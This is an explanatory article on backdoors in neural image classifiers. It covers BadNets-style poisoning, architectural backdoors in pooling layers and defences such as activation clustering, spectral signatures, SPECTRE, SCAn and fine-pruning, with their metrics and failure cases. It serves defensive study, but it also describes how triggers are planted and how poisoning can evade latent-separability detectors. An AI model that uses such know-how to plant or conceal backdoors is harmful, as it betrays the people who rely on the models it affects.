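# Detecting and removing backdoors in image classifiers from their activations, and whether backdoors built into the pooling layer escape

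## Backdoored image classifiers and what a defender can examine

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as a digit or a type of road sign. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that makes the network return a wrong label that someone chose in advance when a picture contains a particular pattern or change, called the trigger. Ordinary pictures do not contain the trigger, so the classifier labels them as expected and testing on them does not reveal the backdoor.

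Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) first demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers in *BadNets*. They considered a user who pays an outside party to train a network, or who downloads a trained one and adapts it. They define a backdoored network as one that reaches the accuracy the user demands on held-out test images, but whose answer on any image with the trigger differs from that of an honestly trained network. The backdoor is targeted if the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance (the target class), and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

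### Backdoors, adversarial examples and poisoning

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that an honestly trained network misclassifies it. The attacker searches for a weakness that training left by accident. In a backdoor attack, the attacker creates the weakness and can freely choose the trigger.

A backdoor and a flaw that nobody planted can look the same from the outside. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how this caused problems for TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that tested backdoor detectors ("trojan" is another word for backdoor). If a small patch reliably makes a network fail, the patch may be a planted trigger or an adversarial pattern that works on any clean network of that kind. The programme's testers therefore made their networks as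 resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could. They also found "natural trojans", which are shortcuts that a network learns from clean data, such as treating a grassy background as evidence of a cow. These differ from backdoors mostly in how they arose, and a finished network contains no record of that.

Data poisoning means tampering with the training images or their labels. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies it by effect. Availability poisoning damages the whole model, so it shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. Targeted poisoning changes the answer on a few chosen images. Backdoor poisoning plants a trigger that works on any image carrying it, so the attacker must be able to alter both the training images and the images the model later receives. Backdoors can also be planted without poisoning.

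### From image to label

The small digit classifier in *BadNets* has all the parts relevant to the discussion below. It takes a 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

The first layer is a convolution. A filter, here a 5 by 5 grid of weights, slides across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies each pixel under the filter by the matching weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. Each result is an activation, and the grid of results from one filter is a channel, or feature map. Sixteen filters give sixteen channels of 24 by 24 activations. In general, if a is the list of activations in one layer, the next layer computes φ(wa + b), where training sets the weights w and constants b, and φ is a fixed function, such as one that replaces negatives with zero.

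A pooling layer, which has no trained weights, then shrinks each channel to 12 by 12 by averaging two-by-two blocks. A second convolution produces 32 channels of 8 by 8, and a second pooling layer reduces these to 4 by 4. The resulting 32 × 4 × 4 = 512 numbers, called the pooled features, are the only information about the image that later layers receive.

Suppose that one channel, before pooling, holds these activations:

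| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

Average pooling over two-by-two blocks gives 0 and 1 in the top row and 1 and 2 in the bottom row. Maximum pooling would give 0, 1, 2 and 8. If the 8 is a response to a trigger in the corner of the image, average pooling reduces it to 2, while maximum pooling keeps it at 8. Many later networks average the entire channel into a single number, which here is 1 with the trigger and 0.5 without it.

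The last layers, the classification layers, take weighted sums of the pooled features and output one score per class, called the logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. For example, if three classes have scores of 4, 2 and 1, softmax gives the first class 84% and the third 4%. Suppose the third is the target class and its score depends on the bottom-right pooled feature above with a weight of 3. The trigger raises that feature from 0 to 2, which raises the score from 1 to 7. The third class now gets 95% and the first 5%. On images without the trigger, the feature stays at 0, so the large weight doesn't affect the score.

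### BadNets, a backdoor in the weights

Real backdoors fall short of this ideal, but those in the 2017 experiments came close. Gu and colleagues added altered, relabeled copies of training images to the training data and did not change the architecture. On the digits, they tested all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another, with a single bright pixel as the trigger. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the clean network's, and the backdoored networks failed to give the attacker's intended label to at most 0.09% of images with the trigger.

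The second experiment used a traffic sign detector and three triggers about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. The backdoored networks classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. A photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it was also classified as a speed-limit sign. Average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3% for the yellow square network, 87.1% for the bomb and 90.2% for the flower, against 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. The bomb network's accuracy fell more on speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 76.3%, so a buyer who checked accuracy class by class would have had a reason to look further.

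The most useful findings for a defender concern the networks' internals. In a traffic sign network with an untargeted backdoor, the activations of the last convolutional layer were averaged over clean images and over images with the trigger. Three groups of neurons appeared to respond only to the trigger, and the others hardly changed. Because these are averages, individual images may not all have followed this pattern. Many later defences start from the same idea, that some neurons respond specifically to the trigger. The digit networks had also learned filters for the trigger in their first layer. The traffic sign networks had no such filters, possibly because signs appear at many sizes and angles, so the network needs several layers to detect the trigger.

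The backdoor also survived partial retraining. When the researchers kept the convolutional layers and retrained the classification layers on Swedish signs, accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. In a network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, the trigger lowered accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points.

A fixed sticker is now the simplest kind of trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also covers faint patterns blended into the whole picture, slight warping, everyday objects such as glasses, and triggers that differ from image to image. Some poisoned images keep their correct labels, so a person checking the labels would find no mistake. TrojAI added triggers that work only on one class of image or only in one position. It also added colour filters over the entire image, which disrupt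 detectors designed to look for a small patch. Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025) argue in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* that fixed patterns remain the more realistic threat where the attacker is an insider with access to the training data, because more elaborate triggers usually also require control of the training algorithm.

### Data, weights and architecture

Reese and colleagues name three places where an attacker can put a backdoor. The first is the training data, as in *BadNets*. The second is the weights, which somebody with access to a trained network can edit directly without touching the data. Abbasi and colleagues include attacks that flip individual bits in a device's memory, which can happen after the buyer has inspected the file. Both routes put the backdoor in the trained parameters, so it is called a weight backdoor. Retraining all the parameters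 from scratch on clean data removes it.

The third place is the architecture, meaning the network's fixed operations and the connections between them. Gu and colleagues considered adding a second network that recognises the trigger and a merging layer that overrides the normal answer. They ruled this out because in their scenario the user specifies the architecture and would notice the addition. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) dropped that restriction and built a backdoor into the pooling layer. Unlike the *BadNets* backdoor, it still worked after the owner had retrained every weight.

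TrojAI left architectural backdoors out of its tests on the grounds that most buyers use well-known published designs, so any departure would need an explanation, and that checking the network definition on delivery is fairly easy. This may well be right, but the check protects only buyers who do it.

### What the defender holds

Defences differ in what they need. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences in *SoK* and found that nearly 60% work on a network after training and about a third intervene during training. The table sets out the main situations.

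| The defender holds | Questions open to the defender | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The training set | Which training images are poisoned? Can a clean network be trained without them? | Backdoors that came in by another route |
| The trained model and a clean reference set | Is the model backdoored? Which is the target class? Can the backdoor be removed? | The poisoned images themselves |
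| The model in use and the images arriving | Does this image carry a trigger? | A verdict on the model before a trigger turns up |
| The model's code and computational graph | Does the network contain an operation or connection that its published design lacks? | Anything held in the weights |

A defender who has the training set can run every image through the network and look for images whose activations are unusual for their label. Buyers of a finished model seldom have the training set.

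The second situation is the usual one in research. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), for example, assumes that the defender has the model's parameters and a small set of images from the same source as the training data, and wants to detect and remove a backdoor. Abad and colleagues call a trusted set of clean images a standard assumption. Aseervatham and colleagues object that such a set may be hard to obtain and that somebody may have tampered with it too. Their objection matters because a method that measures departures from normal depends on a good sample of what is normal.

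Some methods need less access or data. In *ArcGen* (2025), the defender can only submit images and read the class probabilities, but knows roughly what the training data looked like and can train example networks for comparison. The method judges only whether the model as a whole is backdoored. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) uses no images. Its defender sends artificial inputs directly to the network's head, the part that produces the class scores, to test whether the model is backdoored and which class is affected. The attackers in these two papers may manipulate data, training or parameters, but neither threat model mentions a changed architecture.

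A defender who checks images as they arrive has to decide quickly, and a mistake affects a real user. A defender can also inspect the code and computational graph without any images, before anyone runs the model. The graph lists the network's operations and how they connect, so it would show an extra path into a pooling layer. It would not reveal the backdoors in *BadNets*, because the backdoored networks have the same graph as the honest network.

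A defender who can both detect and remove backdoors has no obvious choice between the two. Reese and colleagues point out that detection can always miss a backdoor, while removal somewhat lowers accuracy on clean images and may leave part of the backdoor in place. If the model had no backdoor, removal lowers its accuracy without any benefit.

### Measuring a defence

Clean accuracy is the share of images without the trigger that the network classifies correctly. For a targeted backdoor, the attack success rate is the share of images with the trigger that the network assigns to the attacker's target class. For an untargeted backdoor, it is the share that the network misclassifies. Abbasi and colleagues calculate the rate over all test images, including those that already belong to the target class, which affects comparisons with other papers. With ten classes of equal size, a network with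 no backdoor would score about 10% on their definition, so a defence that lowers the rate to 10% may have removed the backdoor completely.

A removal method should lower the attack success rate without changing clean accuracy. TrojAI combined the two in a measure called fidelity, which is the fraction of the attack success rate removed multiplied by the fraction of clean accuracy kept. If a repair lowers the attack success rate from 95% to 19% and clean accuracy from 90% to 87%, its fidelity is 0.80 × 0.97, or about 0.77. Papers often report only one of these two measurements. Among the defences from security conferences that Abad and colleagues reviewed, about 80% were published with an attack success rate, but only about 39% with clean accuracy.

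Detection is measured by true and false positive rates. A detector normally returns a score, and the defender raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of backdoored models that set off the alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that do. When the detector checks images instead of models, the two rates are the shares of images with and without the trigger that set off the alarm. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

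AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The backdoored model scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. TrojAI adopted AUROC as its main measure after its first choice, cross-entropy, led teams to spend their time adjusting probabilities to avoid heavy penalties for confident mistakes. The drawback of AUROC is that it includes performance at thresholds no one would use in practice.

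A detector's false positive rate matters more when backdoors are rare. About half of the 19,264 networks that TrojAI built had a backdoor, but a company screening downloaded models should expect a much smaller proportion. The table assumes 100,000 models and a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%.

| Share of models with a backdoor | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is correct |
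|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. At a prevalence of 1%, the false positive rate would have to fall below 1% for half the alarms to be correct. The problem is worse when screening images as they arrive, because there are so many. At a false positive rate of 5%, a system that classifies a million clean images a day would stop 50,000 of them.

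Each false alarm leads a defender to discard, investigate or needlessly repair a sound model. False positives were a major problem throughout the TrojAI programme, even though half its models were backdoored. They often arose because a detector had mistaken ordinary misclassification for a backdoor, and teams had to build filters to remove them. Researchers could measure the harm from false alarms by running their defences on clean models, but most of the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed do not discuss what happens in that case.

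## Finding poisoned images by how their activations cluster

A defender who has the training set can look for poisoned images by training a network on it and comparing the activations of images that share a label. If the poisoned images are stop signs with a sticker, relabelled as speed-limit signs, as in *BadNets*, then the speed-limit class contains them alongside real speed-limit signs. The network gives both kinds of image the same label but for different reasons, so their activations may differ.

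These methods assume that, within a single class label, poisoned and clean training images occupy separable regions of activation space, where each image is a point whose coordinates are its activations in some chosen layer. Qi et al. (2023), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, call this the latent separability assumption. They report that the separation appears across a diverse set of poisoning attacks, which is why many defences assume it.

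### Splitting each class in two

The simplest test of the premise is to ask a clustering algorithm to divide each class. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, did this as follows:

1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Run each training image through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the activations by class.
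4. Within each class, reduce the activations to about ten numbers per image, because distances become less informative when there are very many dimensions.
5. Divide the class into two clusters with k-means. This algorithm places two centres, assigns each image to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats until nothing changes.
6. Decide whether one of the clusters is poisoned.

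The method needs no clean reference set. In a test on the MNIST digits, the poisoned images had a small pattern in the corner and were labelled as the next digit up. With 10% of the data poisoned, clustering the activations separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels gave only 58.6%, so the separation comes mostly from what the network has learned. On a set of US traffic signs, with a sticker as the trigger, clustering the activations was 100% accurate.

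A class may also contain several kinds of clean image, and the algorithm could separate those from each other instead of separating clean images from poisoned ones. To test this, Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6. They also poisoned the warning signs, a varied class, with images from two other classes. Accuracy was at least 99.9% in both cases. They suggest that the network had to learn to tell a 4 from a 7, but had no reason to learn to tell a 7 from an 8 because the two share a label.

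### Telling a poisoned class from a clean one

K-means returns two clusters whatever the data look like. For example, if a clean class's activations follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 along one direction, splitting them at the mean reduces the variance within each half to about 0.36, even though the class is a single group. The defender therefore needs another test to decide whether the two clusters reflect a real division.

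One option is to compare the clusters' sizes. In the 2018 experiments, a class with 15% poisoned images split 15 to 85, while clean classes split closer to half and half. A defender who believes an attacker could have poisoned at most a fifth of a class can flag any cluster smaller than that. But clean and poisoned classes can split almost the same way. The most uneven clean classes split 30 to 70, and the warning signs, with 30% poisoned, split 29 to 71.

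The silhouette score instead measures how well the two clusters separate. For each image, a is the average distance to the other images in its own cluster, and b is the average distance to the images in the other cluster. The image's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, so an image with a = 2 and b = 2.5 scores 0.2. The average over the class is near 1 for tight clusters that lie far apart and near 0 for clusters that overlap. Clean classes scored at most 0.11. Most poisoned classes scored 0.15 or more, but the poisoned warning signs scored 0.09, the same as when they were clean.

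Chen and colleagues had the most success with retraining. They removed a suspect cluster, trained a new network on the remaining images and used it to classify the removed ones. The new network should give most images in a clean cluster the label they came with, but it should classify relabelled stop signs as stop signs. They scored each cluster by dividing the number of images that kept their label by the number assigned to the most common other class, and suggested a threshold of 1. Poisoned classes scored between 0 and 0.13, and clean ones scored 3.5 or more. The method requires an extra round of training for each suspect cluster.

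This test also gives the images' true class, so repairing the network takes less training. The researchers relabelled the poisoned digits correctly and continued training the same network. This took 14 passes through the relabelled images, compared with 80 passes through the full data to train from scratch. Error on a mix of clean and poisoned images fell from 31–35% to below 2%.

### Scoring images along one direction

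Clustering puts each image on one side or the other. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, instead gave every image a score for how far it lies from the rest of its class in the direction where the class varies most. If a is an image's list of activations, the score is

s = ((a − mean) · v)²

where the mean is taken over the class and v is the top singular direction, the line along which the class's activations are most spread out. The defender removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

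The method works if the poisoned images cause v to be the direction with the most variance. If a share e of the class is shifted by a distance d along some direction, the variance in that direction grows by e(1 − e)d². With 5% of the class poisoned and a shift of 4, the increase is 0.05 × 0.95 × 16 = 0.76. If the clean variance is 1 in every direction, the variance in this direction becomes 1.76, more than in any other. The class mean moves by only 0.2, so poisoned images lie on average 3.8 from it along this direction and clean ones 0.2. Squaring these distances and adding the clean variance of 1 gives an average score of about 15 for poisoned images and 1 for clean ones.

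With a shift of 1, the variance grows by only 0.05. Variance easily differs by more than this from one direction to another, so v will probably not point along the shift, and the scores will have little to do with the poison.

Tran and colleagues proved that removing the images with the highest scores is enough if d² is at least six times the variance divided by e. In the example above, that requires a shift of about 11. They did not try to tighten the constant, and in practice the method worked with weaker signals than the proof requires.

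They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images each. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class, with a single pixel or a small shape as the trigger. In their main tests, the attack success rate was between 74% and 99.9% before the defence. After they removed the suspected images and retrained the network, the rate was within one percentage point of that in a network trained only on clean data, and clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%. In the worst case, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained in the training set, but the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. The same calculation on raw pixels did not find the poisoned images.

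The defender must estimate in advance how many images could be poisoned, because the method removes one and a half times that number. It removes them from every class, so clean classes lose images too.

### Signals hidden where a class varies little

Activations in a real network vary more in some directions than in others. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that the direction separating poisoned from clean images is often one in which the class varies little. Suppose the clean variance is 3 in the most spread-out direction and 0.25 in the direction of the poison. If poisoning shifts 5% of the images by 2, the variance in the poison's direction rises by 0.19 to 0.44, which is nearly double but still far below 3. The spectral score therefore measures the images along the wrong direction.

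Whitening fixes this by rescaling the activations so that clean images have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, this means dividing by 0.5, the clean standard deviation in the poison's direction. The shift becomes 4 and the variance 1.76, which makes the poison's direction the most spread out.

Whitening requires the mean and covariance of the clean images, but the defender doesn't know which images are clean. SPECTRE therefore uses robust estimators, which give nearly correct values even when a small share of the data is corrupt. These estimators need many images relative to the number of activations, and CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 images per class against 4,096 activations per image. To reduce the number of images needed, SPECTRE keeps only the main directions. The number kept matters because too few can leave out the poison's direction and too many make the estimates inaccurate,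 so SPECTRE tries several numbers and picks the one that makes the remaining outliers stand out most. An image's final score measures its distance from the mean across all the kept directions, with extra weight on directions in which the images are still unusually spread out after whitening.

The table shows the attack success rate after each defence, with trucks relabelled as deer and a single pixel as the trigger.

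| Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral Signatures | Two clusters | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the older defences left the backdoor stronger than it was with no defence. Spectral Signatures removed clean deer images and left the poisoned truck images, which then made up a larger share of the class. The result with 250 poisoned images also differs sharply from the results of Tran and colleagues, who removed most or all of the poison at that number, but with other classes and triggers. Success against one trigger therefore does not reliably predict success against another.

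Hayase and colleagues gave the method the cluster to clean, but then removed a fixed number of images from it at random, so the clustering column doesn't quite test Activation Clustering. Still, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also gives the single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 as a case where poisoned and clean images separate poorly.

The robust estimates account for much of SPECTRE's advantage. Whitening with the robust covariance found 124 of 125 poisoned images, compared with 51 for the ordinary covariance. SPECTRE also removed every poisoned image in nine tests where the attacker kept the labels correct. In five of these, Spectral Signatures found at most one. Against attack variants designed to weaken the spectral signal, SPECTRE kept the success rate below 1%.

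The method does not need a clean reference set, but it must be given the share of poisoned images. It identified the target class correctly in every test where the backdoor worked on more than a third of images. All of these results come from one dataset.

### Triggers that work on only one class

In all of these attacks, the trigger largely determines a poisoned image's activations. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) poisoned a set of German traffic signs using images from a single class. The trigger then caused the network to assign more than half of the images from all classes to the target class. It did the same for at least 98.7% of random pictures that showed no traffic sign. The network had learned to recognise the trigger almost independently of the rest of the image, which would explain why poisoned images form a group of their own.

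A trigger that works only on images from one class prevents this shortcut, because the network has to use both the trigger and the original object. Tang and colleagues found that the activations of poisoned and clean images then overlap. When they set Activation Clustering's threshold to catch 95% of target classes, it flagged no clean classes for ordinary triggers, but for triggers that work on one class it flagged 77.5% of clean classes on the traffic signs and 21.1% on CIFAR-10.

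Their own method, SCAn, uses information from all classes to judge each one. It treats an image's activations as the sum of two parts:

a = μ + ε

Here μ is the same for every image in the class, and ε covers variation such as lighting or angle. SCAn assumes that ε has the same distribution in every class. This is a natural assumption for faces, since anyone can smile or turn away, and Tang and colleagues argue that it also holds for recognizing traffic signs and many other tasks.

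SCAn first estimates the covariance of ε, written S, from a clean reference set. For each class in the training data, it then fits one centre, μ, and alternatively two centres, μ₁ and μ₂, with each image assigned to one of them. The test statistic adds up, over all images in the class, how much closer the second model brings the centre:

J = Σ [(a − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(a − μ) − (a − μⱼ)ᵀS⁻¹(a − μⱼ)]

where μⱼ is the centre to which the image is assigned. The factor S⁻¹ measures distance relative to normal variation, so a small shift counts for a lot in a direction where images rarely differ. K-means has no such correction, and a large difference in lighting can hide a small shift caused by a trigger.

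Two centres fit better than one even in a clean class, so J has no obvious cut-off. SCAn therefore converts J into an anomaly index, which is its distance from the median of all classes divided by the typical deviation. It flags a class when the index exceeds about 7.4.

At the same 95% detection rate, SCAn flagged 0.15% of clean classes on the traffic signs and none on CIFAR-10 when the trigger worked on only one class. It also identified the target class on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and on a set of faces. A clean reference set 0.3% the size of the training data was enough. SCAn still worked when up to 17% of the reference images in each class were poisoned, which partly addresses the concern that someone may have tampered with them.

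The anomaly index fails when most classes are targets, because the median class is then poisoned too. Tang and colleagues considered targeting so many classes a poor strategy for an attacker. On ImageNet, targeting more than half of the classes lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 71.1% and the attack success rate from 99.3% to 58.4%. But in 2025, when Aseervatham and colleagues poisoned all the classes of CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet with visible triggers, SCAn found none of the poisoned images.

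Their own variance-based defence handles this case better and needs no clean reference set. It looks for the trigger in the pixels rather than for clusters of activations. The method trains a network that is too simple to learn the classes well but can memorise a fixed trigger. It then treats the 20 images in each class that this network labels most confidently as suspects. A fixed trigger occupies the same pixels in all of them, so those pixels vary little between images but strongly affect the network's prediction. The method combines these pixels into a candidate trigger and pastes it onto images from other classes. If the network then assigns those images to the suspect class, the method trains a small detector on the candidate and uses it to search the full training set for the trigger.

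Aseervatham and colleagues report F1, a score that is high only if the method finds most of the poisoned images and flags few clean ones. With visible triggers and one target class, the average F1 was 99.2%. With all classes poisoned, it was 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and 66.5% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. F1 fell to zero on Tiny ImageNet when all classes were poisoned and the triggers were 90% transparent. The method assumes that the trigger stays in the same place.

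### When poison fills much of a class

The original methods from 2018 are still standard defences. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging Models* (Tamang, 2026) combined them and tested the result on chest X-rays and CIFAR-10. The combined score gives equal weight to an image's rank within its class by spectral score and to whether the image falls in the smaller of two clusters. The smaller cluster counts only if it holds at most 35% of the class.

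Tamang poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the whole training set and trained five networks in each setting. Because all the poisoned images went into one class, they made up a much larger share of that class than of the whole set.

| Dataset | Poisoned share of target class | Spectral AUROC | Poisoned images flagged by clustering | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 4% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
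| Chest X-rays | 16% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| Chest X-rays | 28% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

On the X-rays, most of the combination's apparent gain over the spectral score comes from how that score ranks images within each class. If 28% of a class is poisoned, a perfect spectral score would place those images in the top 28% of their class. Many clean images in the other class rank equally high, because every class has a top 28%. This limits even a perfect spectral score to an AUROC of about 0.99, 0.94 and 0.90 in the three X-ray settings, almost exactly the values that Tamang measured. The spectral score had therefore separated poisoned from clean X-rays nearly perfectly within the poisoned class, and the clusters mainly added information about which class was poisoned.

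Both methods missed the backdoor in the last row, even though it worked on 97.2% of images with the trigger. Clustering probably missed it because of the size limit. If the two clusters match the clean and poisoned halves, neither is below 35%. Tamang confirmed that the method flagged no image in any class, but did not check how k-means had divided the images.

Tamang does not explain why the spectral score fails, but the formula suggests a reason. Clean images lie at a distance of e × d from the class mean, and poisoned ones at (1 − e) × d. When e is 0.5, both distances are d/2, and squaring removes the difference in sign. The two groups could therefore be far apart, consistent with the premise, and still get the same scores.

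The method also raised false alarms on clean data. Two of the five networks trained on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 produced clusters small enough to pass the size limit, and the method flagged 1,731 of the 50,000 images for one network and 1,499 for the other. The other three networks produced no false alarms. The networks differed only in their random starting point, so a defender could train more than one before discarding any images.

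### Whether poisoned images have to separate

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no method can find poisoned images without assumptions about the attack or the clean data. In ordinary statistics, outliers can be identified because we know roughly how clean data are distributed, for instance along a bell curve. Nobody has such a description for photographs, so without such assumptions a trigger is one more feature that some images have and others lack.

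They illustrate this by pasting computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats while leaving the labels correct. A network trained on these images tended to classify other things wearing hats as cats. But cats with hats are plausible pictures and are correctly labeled, so it is unclear why a detector should flag them. An attacker could also use a natural trojan, which requires no change to the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a network trained on ordinary ImageNet classify it as "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes a network trained on CIFAR-10 more likely to classify a picture as "deer".

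*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied Activation Clustering to triggers that work on unpoisoned networks. The silhouette scores of image sets with and without these triggers overlapped, and many of the clean sets scored higher.

The argument limits what detection can achieve in general, but it leaves room for methods with stated assumptions. Many attacks relabel images, and a stop sign labelled as a speed limit is mislabelled regardless of how one regards the sticker. The retraining test of Chen and colleagues relies on such wrong labels, so it would probably not flag the cats with hats, whose labels are correct. Abbasi and colleagues likewise recommend activation-based filters for relabelled images with a visible patch, and other checks for backdoors that enter through edited weights or a compromised supplier.

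An attacker can also deliberately make the premise fail. Qi et al. showed that poisoning attacks can evade existing defences based on latent separation while keeping the attack success rate high and clean accuracy almost unchanged. The absence of visible clusters in a class is therefore weak evidence that the class is clean, particularly if the attacker may have known about the defence.

In *BARBIE*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) still regard latent separability as a fundamental difference between backdoored and clean models. They think the weakness lies in measuring it by clusters or distances. The last row of Tamang's results fits this view, since a different measure might have found the two halves of the class.

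Jin et al. (2023), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, instead assume that poisoned and clean images are incompatible in training, meaning that learning from one group does not help the network with the other. Their defence reduced the attack success rate to below 1% in 134 of 165 scenarios and lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2%. Khaddaj et al. point out that this assumption can fail too, when the attacker keeps the labels correct and the poisoned images help the network learn the class.

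Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature's strength as g(k + 1) − g(k), where g(k) is the network's average performance on images with the feature when the training set contains k such images. To measure this directly for a small red square on CIFAR-10, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. Their practical detector uses an approximation that needs less computation, and removes the images that contain the strongest feature. It worked against a variety of standard attacks.

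This assumption is harder for an attacker to avoid, because a weak trigger makes a weak backdoor. A natural feature stronger than the trigger would itself make a better trigger, so Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason to flag the weaker one first. But a defender may have a reason, because a detector that removes the strongest feature could discard the images the network needs most. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, since a single extra picture of it helps the network a great deal.

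## Finding and pruning the neurons that carry a backdoor

The methods in the previous section need the training images. A buyer who has only the finished network and a clean reference set can instead look for the neurons that carry the backdoor and prune them (fix their output at zero). In a convolutional network this usually removes a whole channel, and researchers use "neuron", "channel" and "filter" almost interchangeably.

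Pruning assumes that backdoor and normal behaviour use mostly different neurons, so that a defender can remove the backdoor and keep the normal behaviour. But a defender who does not have the trigger cannot see which neurons respond to it. Researchers have instead looked for these neurons using three other properties, which are easy to confuse with one another.

| Property | Definition | What the defender needs |
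|---|---|---|
| Silent | The neuron's average activation on clean images is close to zero | Clean images |
| Sensitive | A small change to the neuron's own weights makes the network misclassify clean images | Clean images and some computation similar to training |
| Amplifying | The weights allow a small change in the image to cause an unusually large change in the channel's output | The weights alone |

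A neuron can have one of these properties without the others. If its weights and bias are zero, it is silent but neither sensitive nor amplifying. A neuron that the network relies on to recognise cats may be sensitive even though it is often active. The definitions do not involve a trigger, so meeting them does not prove that a neuron belongs to a backdoor.

### Cutting the silent neurons

Gu and colleagues had found neurons in their traffic sign network that appeared to respond only to the trigger. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, turned this finding into a defence. They reasoned that a network can learn a backdoor without losing accuracy only if it has spare capacity, and that the backdoor occupies neurons which clean images leave unused. The pruning part works as follows:

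1. Run clean images through the network and record the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer.
2. Prune the channel with the lowest average.
3. Measure clean accuracy again.
4. Repeat until clean accuracy falls below a limit set in advance.

In an example with invented numbers, a layer has five channels, and the defender accepts a loss of up to 4 percentage points in clean accuracy. In one version of the network, the backdoor uses channels B and C. In the other, it uses channel D, which the network also needs for clean images.

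| Channel cut | Its mean clean activation | Clean accuracy afterwards | Attack success, backdoor in B and C | Attack success, backdoor in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92% | 98% | 98% |
| A | 0.00 | 92% | 98% | 98% |
| B | 0.02 | 92% | 55% | 98% |
| C | 0.05 | 91% | 3% | 98% |
| D | 0.90 | 78% | 3% | 20% |

Removing D lowers accuracy too much, so the defender restores it and stops with A, B and C removed, never reaching channel E, which has a mean activation of 1.40. The defender sees only the second and third columns, which are identical for both networks, and so cannot tell that pruning has removed the backdoor from the first network but has not weakened it in the second.

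Liu and colleagues observed the same sequence in real networks. The first neurons they removed responded to neither clean images nor the trigger, so nothing changed. The next ones responded to the trigger, and removing them lowered the attack success rate. After that, clean accuracy began to fall. The attack success rate did not drop until they had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons, so most of the neurons that were silent on clean images had nothing to do with the backdoor.

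This makes silence a weak sign that a network has a backdoor at all. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested a rule that flagged a network if more than 0.1% of its neurons were silent, along with four other detectors, on networks with a *BadNets* backdoor. The five detectors had a combined detection rate of 20% at full numerical precision. After they rounded the weights to 8 bits, a common step before deployment, none of the five detected a backdoor, though it still worked on more than 99% of images with the trigger.

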